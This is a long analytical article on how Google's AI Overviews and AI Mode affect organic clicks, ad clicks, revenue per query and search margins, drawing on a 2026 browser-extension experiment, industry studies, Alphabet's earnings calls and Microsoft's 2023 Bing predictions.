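The extension also recorded when it removed a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the two groups on just the 42% of queries for which Google produced one. They measured organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid links to other websites, and zero-click searches, which they define as searches without an organic click. Under this definition, a search can count as zero-click even if the user clicks an ad and Google earns money from it.

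Agarwal and Sen released the first version of their paper in April 2026 and revised it in June. PPC Land reports the revised estimates, which differ little from the originals.

| Searches for which Google produced a summary | April 2026 version | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all searches | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
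| Effect of the summary on organic clicks | −38% | −39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, summary shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, summary hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Effect of the summary on zero-click searches | +33% | +34.5% |
| Ad clicks per search, shown and hidden | 0.02 and 0.02 | no significant difference |

On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the groups clicked organic results at similar rates, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April version. A larger difference would have suggested that the groups were not comparable to begin with.

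Almost all the lost clicks came from pages with the summary at the top. On those pages, users made 0.32 organic clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. Where the summary appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference to organic clicks. Google chooses the position, so part of this contrast may come from differences in the queries rather than from the position itself.

People who saw the summaries were no happier with Google than people who did not. Both groups rated overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5 and gave similar scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. This gives Google less reason to pay for the summaries, although people who do not notice their absence for two weeks might still miss them when comparing Google with a rival.

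The AI Mode group is harder to interpret, and Agarwal and Sen treat it as exploratory. Many of its members removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all queries (0.36 and 0.53 in the June revision). Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything overstates the clicks per search in AI Mode. The remaining members were also much less satisfied, at 2.9 out of 5. But the extension forced them to use AI Mode for everything, even to reach a site they already had in mind, while people can normally choose it for questions that suit it. The April comparison for this group covers visits to outside sites and not ad clicks, so little can be learned from it about Google's revenue.

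### How much the ad result can bear

People clicked on ads in about 2% of searches whether or not they saw a summary. The summaries reduced unpaid clicks to other websites, which earn Google nothing, but left ad clicks roughly unchanged. A likely reason is that people who click ads often want to buy something, which a summary doesn't let them do. The revised results by query type fit that explanation. Hiding the summary clearly raised organic clicks on informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample. It had no clear effect on organic clicks for searches aimed at a purchase or a particular site, though those estimates are noisy.

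The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much advertising is exposed to summaries. People in the control group made 0.02 ad clicks per search on queries with a summary and 0.05 on queries without one. That means pages with summaries made up 43% of searches but received about 23% of all ad clicks (between 17% and 30%, given the rounding), so Google was mostly showing summaries where it had fewer ad clicks to lose.

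Ad clicks are so rare, however, that the experiment could have missed a costly change. In the April version, the two groups made about 29,400 searches that called for a summary. At 0.02 ad clicks per search, that comes to roughly 600 clicks. Even if every click were independent, chance alone could produce a 16% difference between the groups. The real margin is wider because some people click on far more ads than others. Agarwal and Sen say that they measured this effect less precisely and might need a larger sample to detect a small one.

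For the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) preregistered a sample size for detecting a change of five percentage points in clicks on searches with summaries. That threshold is sensible for organic clicks but far too large for ad clicks, which amount to only about two per hundred searches, so even losing all of them would be a drop of only about two points.

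If pages with summaries earned 23% of Google's search revenue, they would bring in nearly $60 billion a year at the mid-2026 rate, and a 10% fall in their ad clicks would cost Google about $6 billion. A sample of US desktop users is a poor basis for estimating worldwide revenue, but the calculation shows that there could be a large loss even when a study finds "no significant difference". The experiment makes a collapse in ad clicks on these pages very unlikely, but its results are consistent with both Google's "approximately the same rate" and a moderate decline.

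Agarwal and Sen's experiment is too imprecise to confirm or contradict Google's claim that summaries increase searches. Over two weeks, people without summaries made 5 fewer searches than the control group, which averaged 98. The standard error was 8.6, so the data are compatible with anything from 22 fewer searches to 12 more. Google claims 10% more queries only for the types that show summaries, which would mean about 4 extra searches in two weeks for a typical participant. That is close to the observed difference, but far too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

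Agarwal and Sen's study did not measure several things that affect revenue. They counted clicks but did not observe what advertisers paid for them. They studied only desktop computers, and on a phone a summary can fill the first screen and push the ads out of sight. The extension removed summaries from pages that Google had already put together, so the study could not show which ads Google would have chosen for a page without a summary. Any ads inside a summary were presumably removed with it.

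The experiment's larger omission is the effect of summaries on advertisers' bids. Advertisers set bids for the whole market, so hiding summaries from 374 people could not change prices. But if summaries take free visits away from hotels and shoe shops across the country, some may buy ads to replace them, and the auction price would rise for all of them. Google could then earn more from the same number of paid clicks.

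Two weeks is also too short for people to change their habits. By January 2026, Americans had had the summaries for 20 months, and some had probably learned to ask Google more questions or to ignore the ads. Hiding the summaries for two weeks would not undo that. It also could not show how many people would have moved to ChatGPT by now if Google had never offered summaries, and that number may matter more to Google than the clicks.

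### Falling click rates and rising ad shares

Most other evidence comes from comparing periods or pages, and it is mixed. In data from 42 client organisations, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that ad click rates for queries with AI Overviews fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. Organic click rates on those queries fell by 61%, according to PPC Land. If the summaries had caused the whole fall in ad click rates, they would seriously threaten Google's advertising on these pages.

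Seer Interactive's earlier *Google AI Overview Study*, which covers January 2024 to January 2025, gives reasons to doubt that the summaries caused the drop in ad clicks. Click rates on ads fell for queries with and without summaries, and queries that later gained summaries had low click rates even before the summaries appeared. Something other than the summaries was evidently lowering click rates, and Seer Interactive suggests changes in page layout, people tiring of ads and people asking their questions elsewhere.

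The click rate may also have fallen because Google showed more ads, including to more people who were unlikely to click. Google's AI Max tool expanded the reach of ads by matching them to searches that advertisers had not been reaching. Schindler said that it had opened up billions of additional queries in the third quarter of 2025 alone. In that quarter, the last in Seer's data, Alphabet reported that total paid clicks had risen by 7% from a year earlier.

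In the experiment, hiding the summaries left ad clicks at 0.02 per search, the same as on control-group pages that showed them. Control-group pages without summaries had 0.05 ad clicks per search, but the gap arises because Google tends to put summaries on questions that rarely lead to an ad click. Comparing only the two kinds of control-group page could therefore give the false impression that summaries reduce ad clicks by 60%.

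The Pew Research Center study of 900 adults by Chapekis and colleagues has a milder form of the same weakness. Participants clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query, but they make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages in April 2025, weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in between. Even so, the gap in organic clicks is broadly in line with the experiment's results, and the observational studies are wrong mainly about ads.

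Search consultant Aleyda Solis used estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb to compare where clicks on US results pages went in January 2025 and January 2026. Her findings look like good news for Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) gives her figures for four kinds of search.

| Share of clicks, January 2025 to January 2026 | Free listings | Text ads | All ads, including shopping ads |
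|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 73% to 50% | 3% to 16% | 16% to 36% |
| Jeans | 73% to 56% | 7% to 16% | 18% to 34% |
| Greeting cards | 88% to 75% | 9% to 16% | 10% to 19% |
| Online games | 95% to 84% | 3% to 13% | not given |

These are shares of clicks, so the ads' share can rise even if ads get no more clicks. Suppose 100 clicks on headphone searches included 73 on free listings and 16 on ads, and summaries removed 40% of the free clicks, as in the experiment. About 71 clicks would remain, and the same 16 ad clicks would make up 23% of them. Similarweb's figure is 36%, so the lost free clicks explain only part of the rise, and they explain even less if many headphone searches have no summary.

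Something else must have moved clicks towards ads. Google may have shown more ads or made them more prominent, or shops that had lost free visits may have started buying ads to replace them. Only the last would be an effect of AI summaries, and comparing two Januaries cannot separate it from the others. To test this convincingly, Google would have to withhold summaries from whole regions for long enough that advertisers changed their bids. Google could run such a test but has not published one.

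The experiment deserves more weight than these studies on whether a summary directly stops people from clicking on ads, and it found no sign that summaries do. Ad prices could push revenue either way, but the only evidence on them is Google's own statements and its total revenue. Rijo reported that this revenue kept growing in 2026 on more paid clicks at slightly higher prices.

### The websites that supply the answers

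The websites whose pages Google summarises are the clearest losers. Agarwal and Sen write in an article for ProMarket that links inside the summaries made up only about 8% of clicks in the experiment, so they replaced few of the visits lost from links elsewhere on the page. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a smaller effect across Wikipedia. They compared about half a million English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced summaries by default. Search traffic to the English versions fell by about 5% more than traffic to the other versions. The effect of each summary shown was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and many of their searches had no summary.

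Google may bear part of this loss fairly soon, because it also sells ads on other companies' websites. In the third quarter of 2026, it showed 14% fewer ads on these partner sites, according to Rijo. But Google passes most of that revenue on to the sites, and they may be losing visitors for other reasons.

Over time, the summaries could also cost Google money by reducing the supply of content. At least half of the pages cited in the summaries that Xu and colleagues collected carry display ads, and those pages lose ad income when they lose readers. If publishers write less, or block Google, the summaries will have less to draw on. Regulators could also make Google pay sooner. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work without paying them adequately or giving them a workable way to refuse.

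A short summary may cost Google less than a tenth of a cent to produce, so a licence fee of a tenth of a cent per summary would more than double that cost. If 40% of 5 trillion yearly searches carried a summary, the fees would total $2 billion a year, which Google could easily afford out of search revenue of about $250 billion.

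## Google AI Mode: more queries, less revenue per query

AI Overviews appear on Google's ordinary results page, while AI Mode replaces that page with a conversation in which each question can build on the last. People open it from a tab on the search page or by asking a follow-up question under an AI Overview. They can type a question of any length, and Gemini splits it into several searches, runs them at the same time and writes one long answer with links.

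Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States in May 2025 and extended it to 40 languages that summer. Alphabet said that by October 2025 AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users and its US queries had doubled in one quarter. A year later, Pichai said that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches and that one in five used voice, images or documents, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

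AI Mode makes advertising harder because its pages have less room for ads and its queries are more specific. An ordinary results page for "running shoes" has room for a row of shopping ads, several text ads above the listings and more below them. An AI Mode answer is mostly paragraphs, so an ad has to interrupt the text or come after it. And while hundreds of shops bid on "running shoes", few would think to bid on a question about shoes for a flat-footed beginner who trains on gravel. Google's AI Max tool partly solves the bidding problem by bidding on keywords that advertisers would not otherwise have targeted, according to AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again*.

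### Ads inside a conversation

*Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes Google's ads for AI Mode, including sponsored product listings, conversational ads that respond to the user's questions, and tests of sponsored recommendations within the written answer. Multi-turn ads appear as a conversation goes on. Someone's first question about kitchens may reveal little, but by the third they may have mentioned a budget and a town, so a local kitchen fitter would pay more to reach them.

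On 28 October 2026, Google said it was expanding multi-turn ads in the United States and taking AI Mode ads to other countries. It did not say which countries would come first. Until then, it had tested the ads only in the United States, according to a Register report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). AI Mode queries elsewhere had therefore earned no advertising revenue.

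Schindler also told investors that people click on sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as on organic ones. That is encouraging, since people often skip ads, but he gave no figures. The comparison also doesn't show how many conversations contain a sponsored listing, and AI Mode users may click very little overall. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people sent to AI Mode made fewer organic clicks per search than the control group.

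### The slowdown of the third quarter

Google announced the expansion on the day Alphabet published its results for the third quarter of 2026. Google Search & other brought in $63.35 billion, 12% more than a year earlier but $1.5 billion less than analysts had expected. Growth had been 19% in the first quarter, according to *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and 17% in the second. Yet Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, though he did not give the rate. According to a Chinese translation of the third-quarter call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), he added that the growth included commercial queries.

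An analyst asked why faster growth in queries wasn't producing faster growth in revenue. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*, gives the fullest account of Schindler's answer, which had four parts:

- Currency movements were "the single largest driver" of the slowdown since the second quarter. Google sells much of its advertising in other currencies, so exchange rates affect its revenue in dollars.
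- Retailers in the Asia-Pacific region suffered when the European Union ended its customs exemption for low-value parcels.
- Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily on ads around the football World Cup in the second quarter, and their spending then settled down.
- AI Mode queries grew strongly and held revenue growth back "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode".

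The Slashdot extract mentions only the last of these and presents it as the cause of the slowdown, which makes AI Mode look more important than Schindler said it was.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, added that growth looked slower because the same quarter of 2025 had been unusually strong. Search revenue grew 14.5% in that quarter, and she estimated the effect of the harder comparison at about three percentage points. Two-year growth, which largely removes this effect, slowed only from about 30% in the second quarter to 28% in the third.

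These statements imply a rough upper limit on how much AI Mode contributed to the five-point slowdown in growth. If the comparison with 2025 explains three points, Schindler's four causes explain the other two. Currency mattered more than AI Mode, so AI Mode can account for at most one point, or about $570 million in the quarter. If the harder comparison overlaps with the other causes and should not be subtracted first, the limit rises to 2.5 points, or $1.4 billion. Both limits assume that Google ranked the causes honestly and that nothing else pushed growth up. They also cover only the change since the second quarter, so they leave out any revenue that AI Mode was already costing Google in the spring, because that loss had slowed growth then too.

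Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6% the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). Alphabet had also reported earnings of $2.12 a share, when analysts had expected about $3.01, and a 24% fall in net income. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the fall in net income to Alphabet's holdings in other companies, which lost $8.66 billion after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. Alphabet had also spent more cash than it took in and expected its capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027. The main good news was that cloud revenue had more than doubled.

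A search shortfall of $1.5 billion a quarter is $6 billion a year, and the fall in market value was more than 80 times that. The share price alone doesn't show whether investors lowered their expectations for search for many years to come or were reacting mostly to the spending.

### Fewer new clicks at slightly higher prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing gives the change in paid clicks and in cost per click. Rijo reports that paid clicks grew 11% and cost per click grew 4% in the first nine months of 2026. The first quarter's figures can be estimated from these.

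| Growth from a year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | about 12% (estimate) | 13% | 8% |
| Cost per click | about 5% (estimate) | 3% | 4% |
| The two multiplied | about 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Reported search revenue | 19% | 17% | 12% |

The slowdown between the second and third quarters came entirely from clicks, whose growth fell by five points while price growth rose slightly.

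Growth in cost per click rose from 3% to 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that currency was the largest cause. Exchange rates change the dollar value of a click in Germany or Japan, but they don't directly affect how many people click. A large currency effect should therefore have slowed growth in cost per click.

A change in the mix of clicks could reconcile the figures. If Asian retailers had been buying large numbers of cheap clicks from European shoppers and then stopped, the number of clicks would fall and the average price per click would rise, which could hide the effect of currency. AI Mode could have a similar effect if it mostly removed cheap clicks. Schindler's account may well be right, but the published figures do not confirm it, and we would also expect a slowdown in clicks if people were moving to a format with fewer ads.

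Paid clicks also include those in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and a click on a mobile game ad counts as much as one on a mortgage ad. A bad quarter for game advertising could slow growth in the total even if people clicked on search ads as often as before.

The figures don't include growth in queries. If queries grew faster than paid clicks, paid clicks per query fell. Revenue per query fell only if queries grew faster than revenue, which grew faster than paid clicks because each click cost advertisers more. The table shows what different rates of query growth would imply, treating all the clicks and revenue as coming from search.

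| If queries grew by | Paid clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3% | +7% |
| 8% | no change | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | no change |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |

"The fastest in five years" is consistent with every row. Given Schindler's remark, AI Mode probably made average revenue per query lower than it would otherwise have been. The average may still have risen, because prices were rising and Google was putting ads on more of its ordinary searches.

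The meaning of "query" may also have changed, and Google has not explained how it counts conversations. If every follow-up counts as a query, a person who once made one search and now asks four questions to meet the same need adds three queries. Revenue per query from that person would then fall by three quarters even if Google earned the same total.

### The claim that most AI Mode queries are incremental

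Schindler gave two reasons why lower revenue per query should not worry investors. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental" and that many are "upper funnel queries", meaning questions people ask before they have decided what to buy.

Schindler's first argument seems to conflict with what he had said about the slowdown. A query that would not have happened without AI Mode lowers average revenue per query if it earns nothing, but it leaves total revenue unchanged. AI Mode can therefore reduce total search revenue only through queries that would have happened anyway. Schindler may have meant only that AI Mode explained the gap between query growth and revenue growth, which was what the analyst had asked about. But if he meant that revenue was lower than it would have been without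 AI Mode, he was conceding some cannibalisation.

AI Mode can increase the number of queries and still reduce total revenue. Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn 4 cents each. AI Mode takes over five of them and attracts six queries that people would not otherwise have made, so about 55% of its 11 queries are incremental. If each AI Mode query earns 1.6 cents, total revenue falls from 400 cents to 397.6, although the number of queries grows by 6%.

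According to the formula for profit per AI query, AI Mode adds to Google's profit when the ratio of profit on an AI query to profit on an ordinary search exceeds the share of AI queries that replace ordinary searches. If more than half of AI Mode queries are incremental, fewer than half replace ordinary searches, so Google can gain even if an AI Mode query earns less than half the profit of an ordinary search. Queries that would otherwise have gone to a rival such as ChatGPT lower this threshold further. With the earlier invented figures, in which an ordinary search earns 4 cents and costs 0.5 cents, the thresholds are as follows.

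| Displaced share of AI Mode queries | Profit needed per AI Mode query | Revenue needed if an answer costs 0.5 cents | Revenue needed if it costs 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.6 cents | 2.1 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 30% | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents | 3.1 cents |
| 15% | 0.5 cents | 1.0 cents | 2.5 cents |

The last column is the most worrying. AI Mode answers are longer than summaries and draw on more pages, so they presumably cost more, and the threshold applies to profit after that cost. If each answer costs 2 cents and just over half of AI Mode queries are incremental, AI Mode would have to earn nearly as much revenue per query as ordinary search. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Gemini 4 Argon model is available in AI Mode only to paying subscribers, which limits Google's cost.

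Google could truthfully report that most AI Mode queries are incremental even if every conversation displaced a search. If a person who would have searched once for car insurance instead asks AI Mode four questions about it, three of the four queries (75%) are incremental, but the conversation has displaced the one search that insurers would have paid to advertise on. If that search would have made 3.5 cents of profit, the four answers have to make almost 0.9 cents each to replace it.

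An AI Mode query may also replace several ordinary searches, because it is long. Someone planning a weekend away might once have searched separately for hotels, trains and restaurants, and might now ask about all three at once. If each AI query that displaces ordinary searches replaces two of them, the threshold doubles. At a displaced share of 45%, an AI query then has to earn 90% of the profit on an ordinary search. The effect on all the searches a person makes over several months would be more informative than the share of queries that are incremental, because it doesn't depend on how Google counts a conversation.

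Google may have measured this by withholding AI Mode from some users, since it told investors as early as October 2025 that AI Mode was increasing the total number of queries. It has not published its method, the size of the majority or the value of the searches that AI Mode replaces.

### Early questions and later purchases

Schindler's second argument was that early questions let Google "capture new, high-value commercial intent". But early questions are usually worth less per click. Suppose a shop makes $100 on each pushchair it sells. If one in 20 people who click on its ad after searching for the exact model buy it, the shop can pay up to $5 a click. If one in 200 people who click after asking what to look for in a pushchair buy one, it can pay up to 50 cents. Ehsan expects advertisers to pay less for early questions until Google can show that they lead to sales.

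AI Mode might still benefit Google if it leads to purchases that people complete through the ordinary results page. A parent who learns about pushchairs in AI Mode on Monday might search for a model on Friday and click on an ad. Google would earn the $5 from that click, but none of it would be counted as AI Mode revenue. In that case, revenue per AI Mode query would understate the feature's value.

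But the same conversation could make later searches unnecessary. If AI Mode compares six pushchairs, picks one and links to a shop, the parent may never make the dozen searches that used to come between the first idea and the purchase. Several shops would have been bidding to advertise on those searches. A count of AI Mode queries would include the extra question at the start but would not show the revenue lost from the later searches. Pichai's remark that commercial queries grew too is mildly reassuring, but he gave no figure, and a commercial query in AI Mode may have replaced a more valuable one on the results page.

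### A temporary lag

The more hopeful reading is that AI Mode earns less because Google has barely started selling ads in it. Pichai said Google's approach to AI in search was to build the experience first, "followed by monetization", and compared it with the move to mobile phones more than a decade earlier.

The best evidence for this reading is that AI Mode had no ads outside the United States until the end of October 2026. Suppose ordinary searches earned the same everywhere, and a third of AI Mode queries came from the United States. If those US queries each earned half as much as an ordinary search and the rest earned nothing, AI Mode's worldwide average would be a sixth of ordinary search revenue per query. Bringing other countries up to the US level would triple that average without any improvement in the ads. Some of the gap should therefore close as Google extends the ads, though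 nobody outside the company knows how much.

The shift to mobile is a real precedent, but Google's figures followed a different pattern then. In the third quarter of 2012, Google reported 33% more paid clicks than a year earlier and a 15% lower cost per click. People clicked on many ads on their phones but seldom bought anything on a small screen, so advertisers paid less. Shops then built better mobile sites, paying by phone became easier, and in 2013 Google changed its ad system so that campaigns covered phones by default. Search revenue kept growing throughout. In 2026, growth in clicks slowed while prices held up. Better shopping sites won't reverse that slowdown, although more places for ads might.

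Mobile search showed that total revenue can keep growing while a less profitable format spreads. It didn't show whether revenue per query recovers, because Google never published that figure for mobile. Phones let people search in places where they had no computer, so many mobile queries were clearly ones they wouldn't otherwise have made. It's less clear how many new occasions for searching AI Mode creates, since people use it on devices they already searched on.

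Short video is a closer match for revenue per unit of use. YouTube introduced Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, to compete with TikTok, and began adding ads widely in 2022. For years, investors worried that viewers were leaving longer videos that earned more. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs was still asking how viewing compared with revenue in the call covered by AdExchanger's *Based on its Q3 earnings maybe AIphabet should just change its name*. In October 2025, about three years after the ads were widely introduced, Google said that Shorts earned more per hour watched in the United States than traditional ads in its longer videos. But Shorts can show an ad between any two videos, where it doesn't compete with the video before it, while an ad for a pushchair in AI Mode appears beside an answer that may recommend a different one.

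Google's executives choose precedents that turned out well, but voice assistants are a less encouraging one. Google Assistant answered questions on phones and speakers for years without becoming an important place for ads, because a spoken answer has no room for a row of them. AI Mode has a screen, so it should do better, but a popular new format doesn't always earn as much as the old one.

Google may also earn money in ways other than selling clicks. It plans to let AI agents make bookings and purchases within search. 网易's account of the call mentions a common protocol for commerce, another for payments by agents, and a shopping cart that works across shops. If Google charged for completed sales, an AI Mode conversation that ended in a purchase could earn more than several ad clicks. But shops would have to let Google handle more of the sale, and some will resist.

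### A lasting fall

The more pessimistic reading is that AI answers are inherently a worse place for ads. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that every reason Google gave for the slowdown is temporary except the shift to AI Mode. Exchange rates reverse, retailers adjust to new customs rules, and the World Cup happens only every four years, but people who get used to asking AI Mode are unlikely to go back to reading a page of links.

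Google's auction earns most when many advertisers are competing for someone who hasn't chosen yet, and a useful answer narrows the choice. If the competing ads appear only after the model has recommended a product, some of the people who would once have clicked on them will already have decided. Google could put more ads in the conversation, but ads that crowd or contradict the answer would make it less useful.

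Fewer places for ads could raise the price of each one, because advertisers who used to share a page would compete for a single position. That would protect some of the revenue, but only where several advertisers want to advertise in the same conversation, and more specific questions are likely to attract fewer advertisers.

Competition may also keep Google from showing as many ads in AI Mode as would earn it the most in the short run. Google could fill ordinary results pages with ads for years because most people had no other search engine they liked as much, but people who find AI Mode too commercial can ask the same question in ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant. The examples of mobile and short video are least useful against this part of the argument, because Google faced no comparable rival in mobile search.

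The evidence so far makes a mixture of the two readings more likely than either one. The missing ads outside the United States were a temporary problem, but the shortage of space and the narrowing of choice are part of the format. AI Mode could keep earning less per query and still raise Google's profit if enough of its queries are new or would have gone to a rival. Total search revenue is still growing at 12%, not collapsing as some people predicted in 2023, but this growth doesn't directly measure what AI Mode adds or takes away.

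### Data that would separate the two

Google has not published how many queries AI Mode handles, how fast total queries are growing, how much less an AI Mode query earns, how many AI Mode answers carry an ad, or what an answer costs. Outsiders could test both readings with even two or three of those figures for several quarters.

The most useful comparison would be US revenue per AI Mode conversation against revenue from the same kinds of question on ordinary results pages. Google has had ads in AI Mode longest in the United States, so if the gap is only temporary, it should be narrowing there first. If Google puts ads in a growing share of US conversations and revenue per conversation barely changes, the format is the more likely cause of the gap. Worldwide figures would be misleading for a while, because adding ads in new countries will raise the average even if the US gap never closes.

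A second test would track people instead of queries. Google could withhold AI Mode from a random group for a year or more and compare each group's total ad revenue, including revenue from later searches. This would capture both the purchases that AI Mode prompts and the searches it makes unnecessary. The test would become harder to run as Google merges AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary results into one service, because AI Mode would be harder to withhold separately.

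The next quarterly report will probably settle very little. Search revenue grew by 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*, so the year-over-year comparison becomes harder again. If two-year growth stays at 28%, one-year growth would slow to about 10% in the fourth quarter of 2026, even if AI Mode did no further damage.

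## Microsoft's 2023 prediction that search margins would fall

Microsoft predicted that AI would make search as a whole less profitable, more than three years before Google told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its search engine, Bing, that used an OpenAI model to answer questions in a chat. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that the gross margin of search "is going to drop forever", according to *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), an Irish Times reprint of a Financial Times interview.

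Nadella expected falling search margins to hurt Google far more than Microsoft. He said search profit was "incremental" for Microsoft, while Google had to "defend it all". In an interview quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, he said he needed only "a few more users", whereas his competitor had to keep all its users and all its gross margin.

### What a point of market share was worth

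In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors on launch day, a Morgan Stanley analyst mentioned a cost of "a couple of cents per query" and a world total of 10 billion queries a day. According to the web analytics firm Statcounter, Bing handled about 3% of the world's searches at the time and Google 93%. At those shares, an extra two cents on every search would have cost Microsoft about $2.2 billion a year and Google $68 billion. Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes search, made an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2022.

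Microsoft told investors that each point of share it gained in search advertising was a $2 billion revenue opportunity. Companies spent over half a trillion dollars on digital advertising in 2022, and about 40% of that went to search, so 1% of the search market is about $2 billion. That amount spread over 1% of the world's queries is about 5.5 cents a query. After paying two cents for the AI answer, Microsoft would keep 3.5 cents a query, or nearly $1.3 billion per point of share, before payments to partners and other costs.

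Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said on the call that each new user or extra use would add to gross profit even at the higher cost of serving it. But Microsoft would also bear the extra cost on the searches it already had. If that extra cost were two cents per search, Microsoft would have to gain about 1.7 percentage points of market share to cover it.

Winning a point of advertising share is also harder than the share of searches suggests. Microsoft already earned $11 billion from search, more than 5% of the market, with 3% of searches. Most of its share was on Windows PCs, where people are more likely to be shopping or working than on a phone. Nadella said in Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important* that Google made more money on Windows than Microsoft did, so Microsoft could reach at least some of the users he wanted through Windows.

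### Google's margin since 2022

Alphabet doesn't publish a gross margin for search. The closest figure it regularly reports is the operating margin of Google Services, a segment that also includes YouTube, ads on partner sites, subscriptions and devices. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, including spending on research, marketing and administration that gross margin leaves out.

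| Google Services operating margin | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35.7% | 34.4% | 30.8% | 29.8% | 32.6% |
| 2023 | 35.1% | 35.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 2024 | 39.6% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| 2025 | 42.3% | 40.1% | 38.5% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | 45.3% | 42–44% (estimate) | 40.7% | | |

The margins come from revenue and operating income in Alphabet's filings and earnings calls. The 2022 margins use figures that Alphabet restated in 2023 after changing how it divides shared costs among its businesses. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the 45.3% margin. Rijo reports operating income of $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

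The estimate of Google Services' operating income for the second quarter of 2026 starts from Alphabet's total of $40.8 billion (PPC Land, 2026). Google Cloud contributed about $8.8 billion of that, based on the 35.6% margin in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Net costs outside the two segments were $7.5 billion in the first quarter and $9.7 billion in the third. If second-quarter net costs were between those amounts, Google Services earned $39.5 billion to $41.7 billion.

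On this measure, the first half of Nadella's prediction was wrong for more than three years. The margin rose by about eight points between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. Starting from 2022 makes the rise look larger, because that was a poor year for online advertising, but Google has also exceeded its 2021 margin of 37.1%, on the same restated basis, every year since 2024.

Alphabet's gross margin, the measure Nadella talked about, also rose, from 55% in 2022 to 60% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 62% in the first quarter of 2026. It is unlikely that gains in other businesses hid a fall in search margins. Search brings in about two-thirds of Google Services' revenue, so if its operating margin had fallen by five points since 2022, the margin on the remaining third would have had to rise by more than 30 points to produce the total in the table.

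### Accounting, job cuts and payments to partners

The rise in margin doesn't prove that AI answers were cheap, because several other things changed at the same time. In January 2023, Alphabet began to spread the cost of a server over six years instead of four, which lowered that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. If the whole reduction had gone to Google Services, it would account for 1.4 points of the 2.6-point rise in margin from 2022 to 2023. Some of the reduction went to Cloud, so the effect was smaller.

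Alphabet also announced about 12,000 job cuts that month. It left the severance charges out of its segment results, so Google Services' results reflected the lower payroll but not the cost of the cuts. The company's workforce fell from about 190,000 at the end of 2022 to about 182,500 a year later. Assuming each of those 7,500 or so jobs cost $300,000 a year, the saving would be about $2.3 billion, or 0.8 points of Google Services' margin. Slower hiring afterwards probably mattered more. Alphabet's workforce barely grew in 2024, while Google Services' revenue grew by 20% from 2022 to 2024.

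Traffic acquisition costs also took a smaller share of revenue.

| Period | Traffic acquisition costs | Share of advertising revenue | Share of Google Services revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $49.0 billion | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $13.7 billion | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $16.6 billion | 20.2% | 17.4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $15.2 billion | 19.7% | 17.0% |
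| Second quarter of 2026 | $16.2 billion | 19.8% | 17.1% |

The 2024 figure is from FXStreet (2024). As a share of Google Services' revenue, these payments fell by a little over two percentage points between 2022 and early 2026, equal to about a quarter of the eight-point rise in margin.

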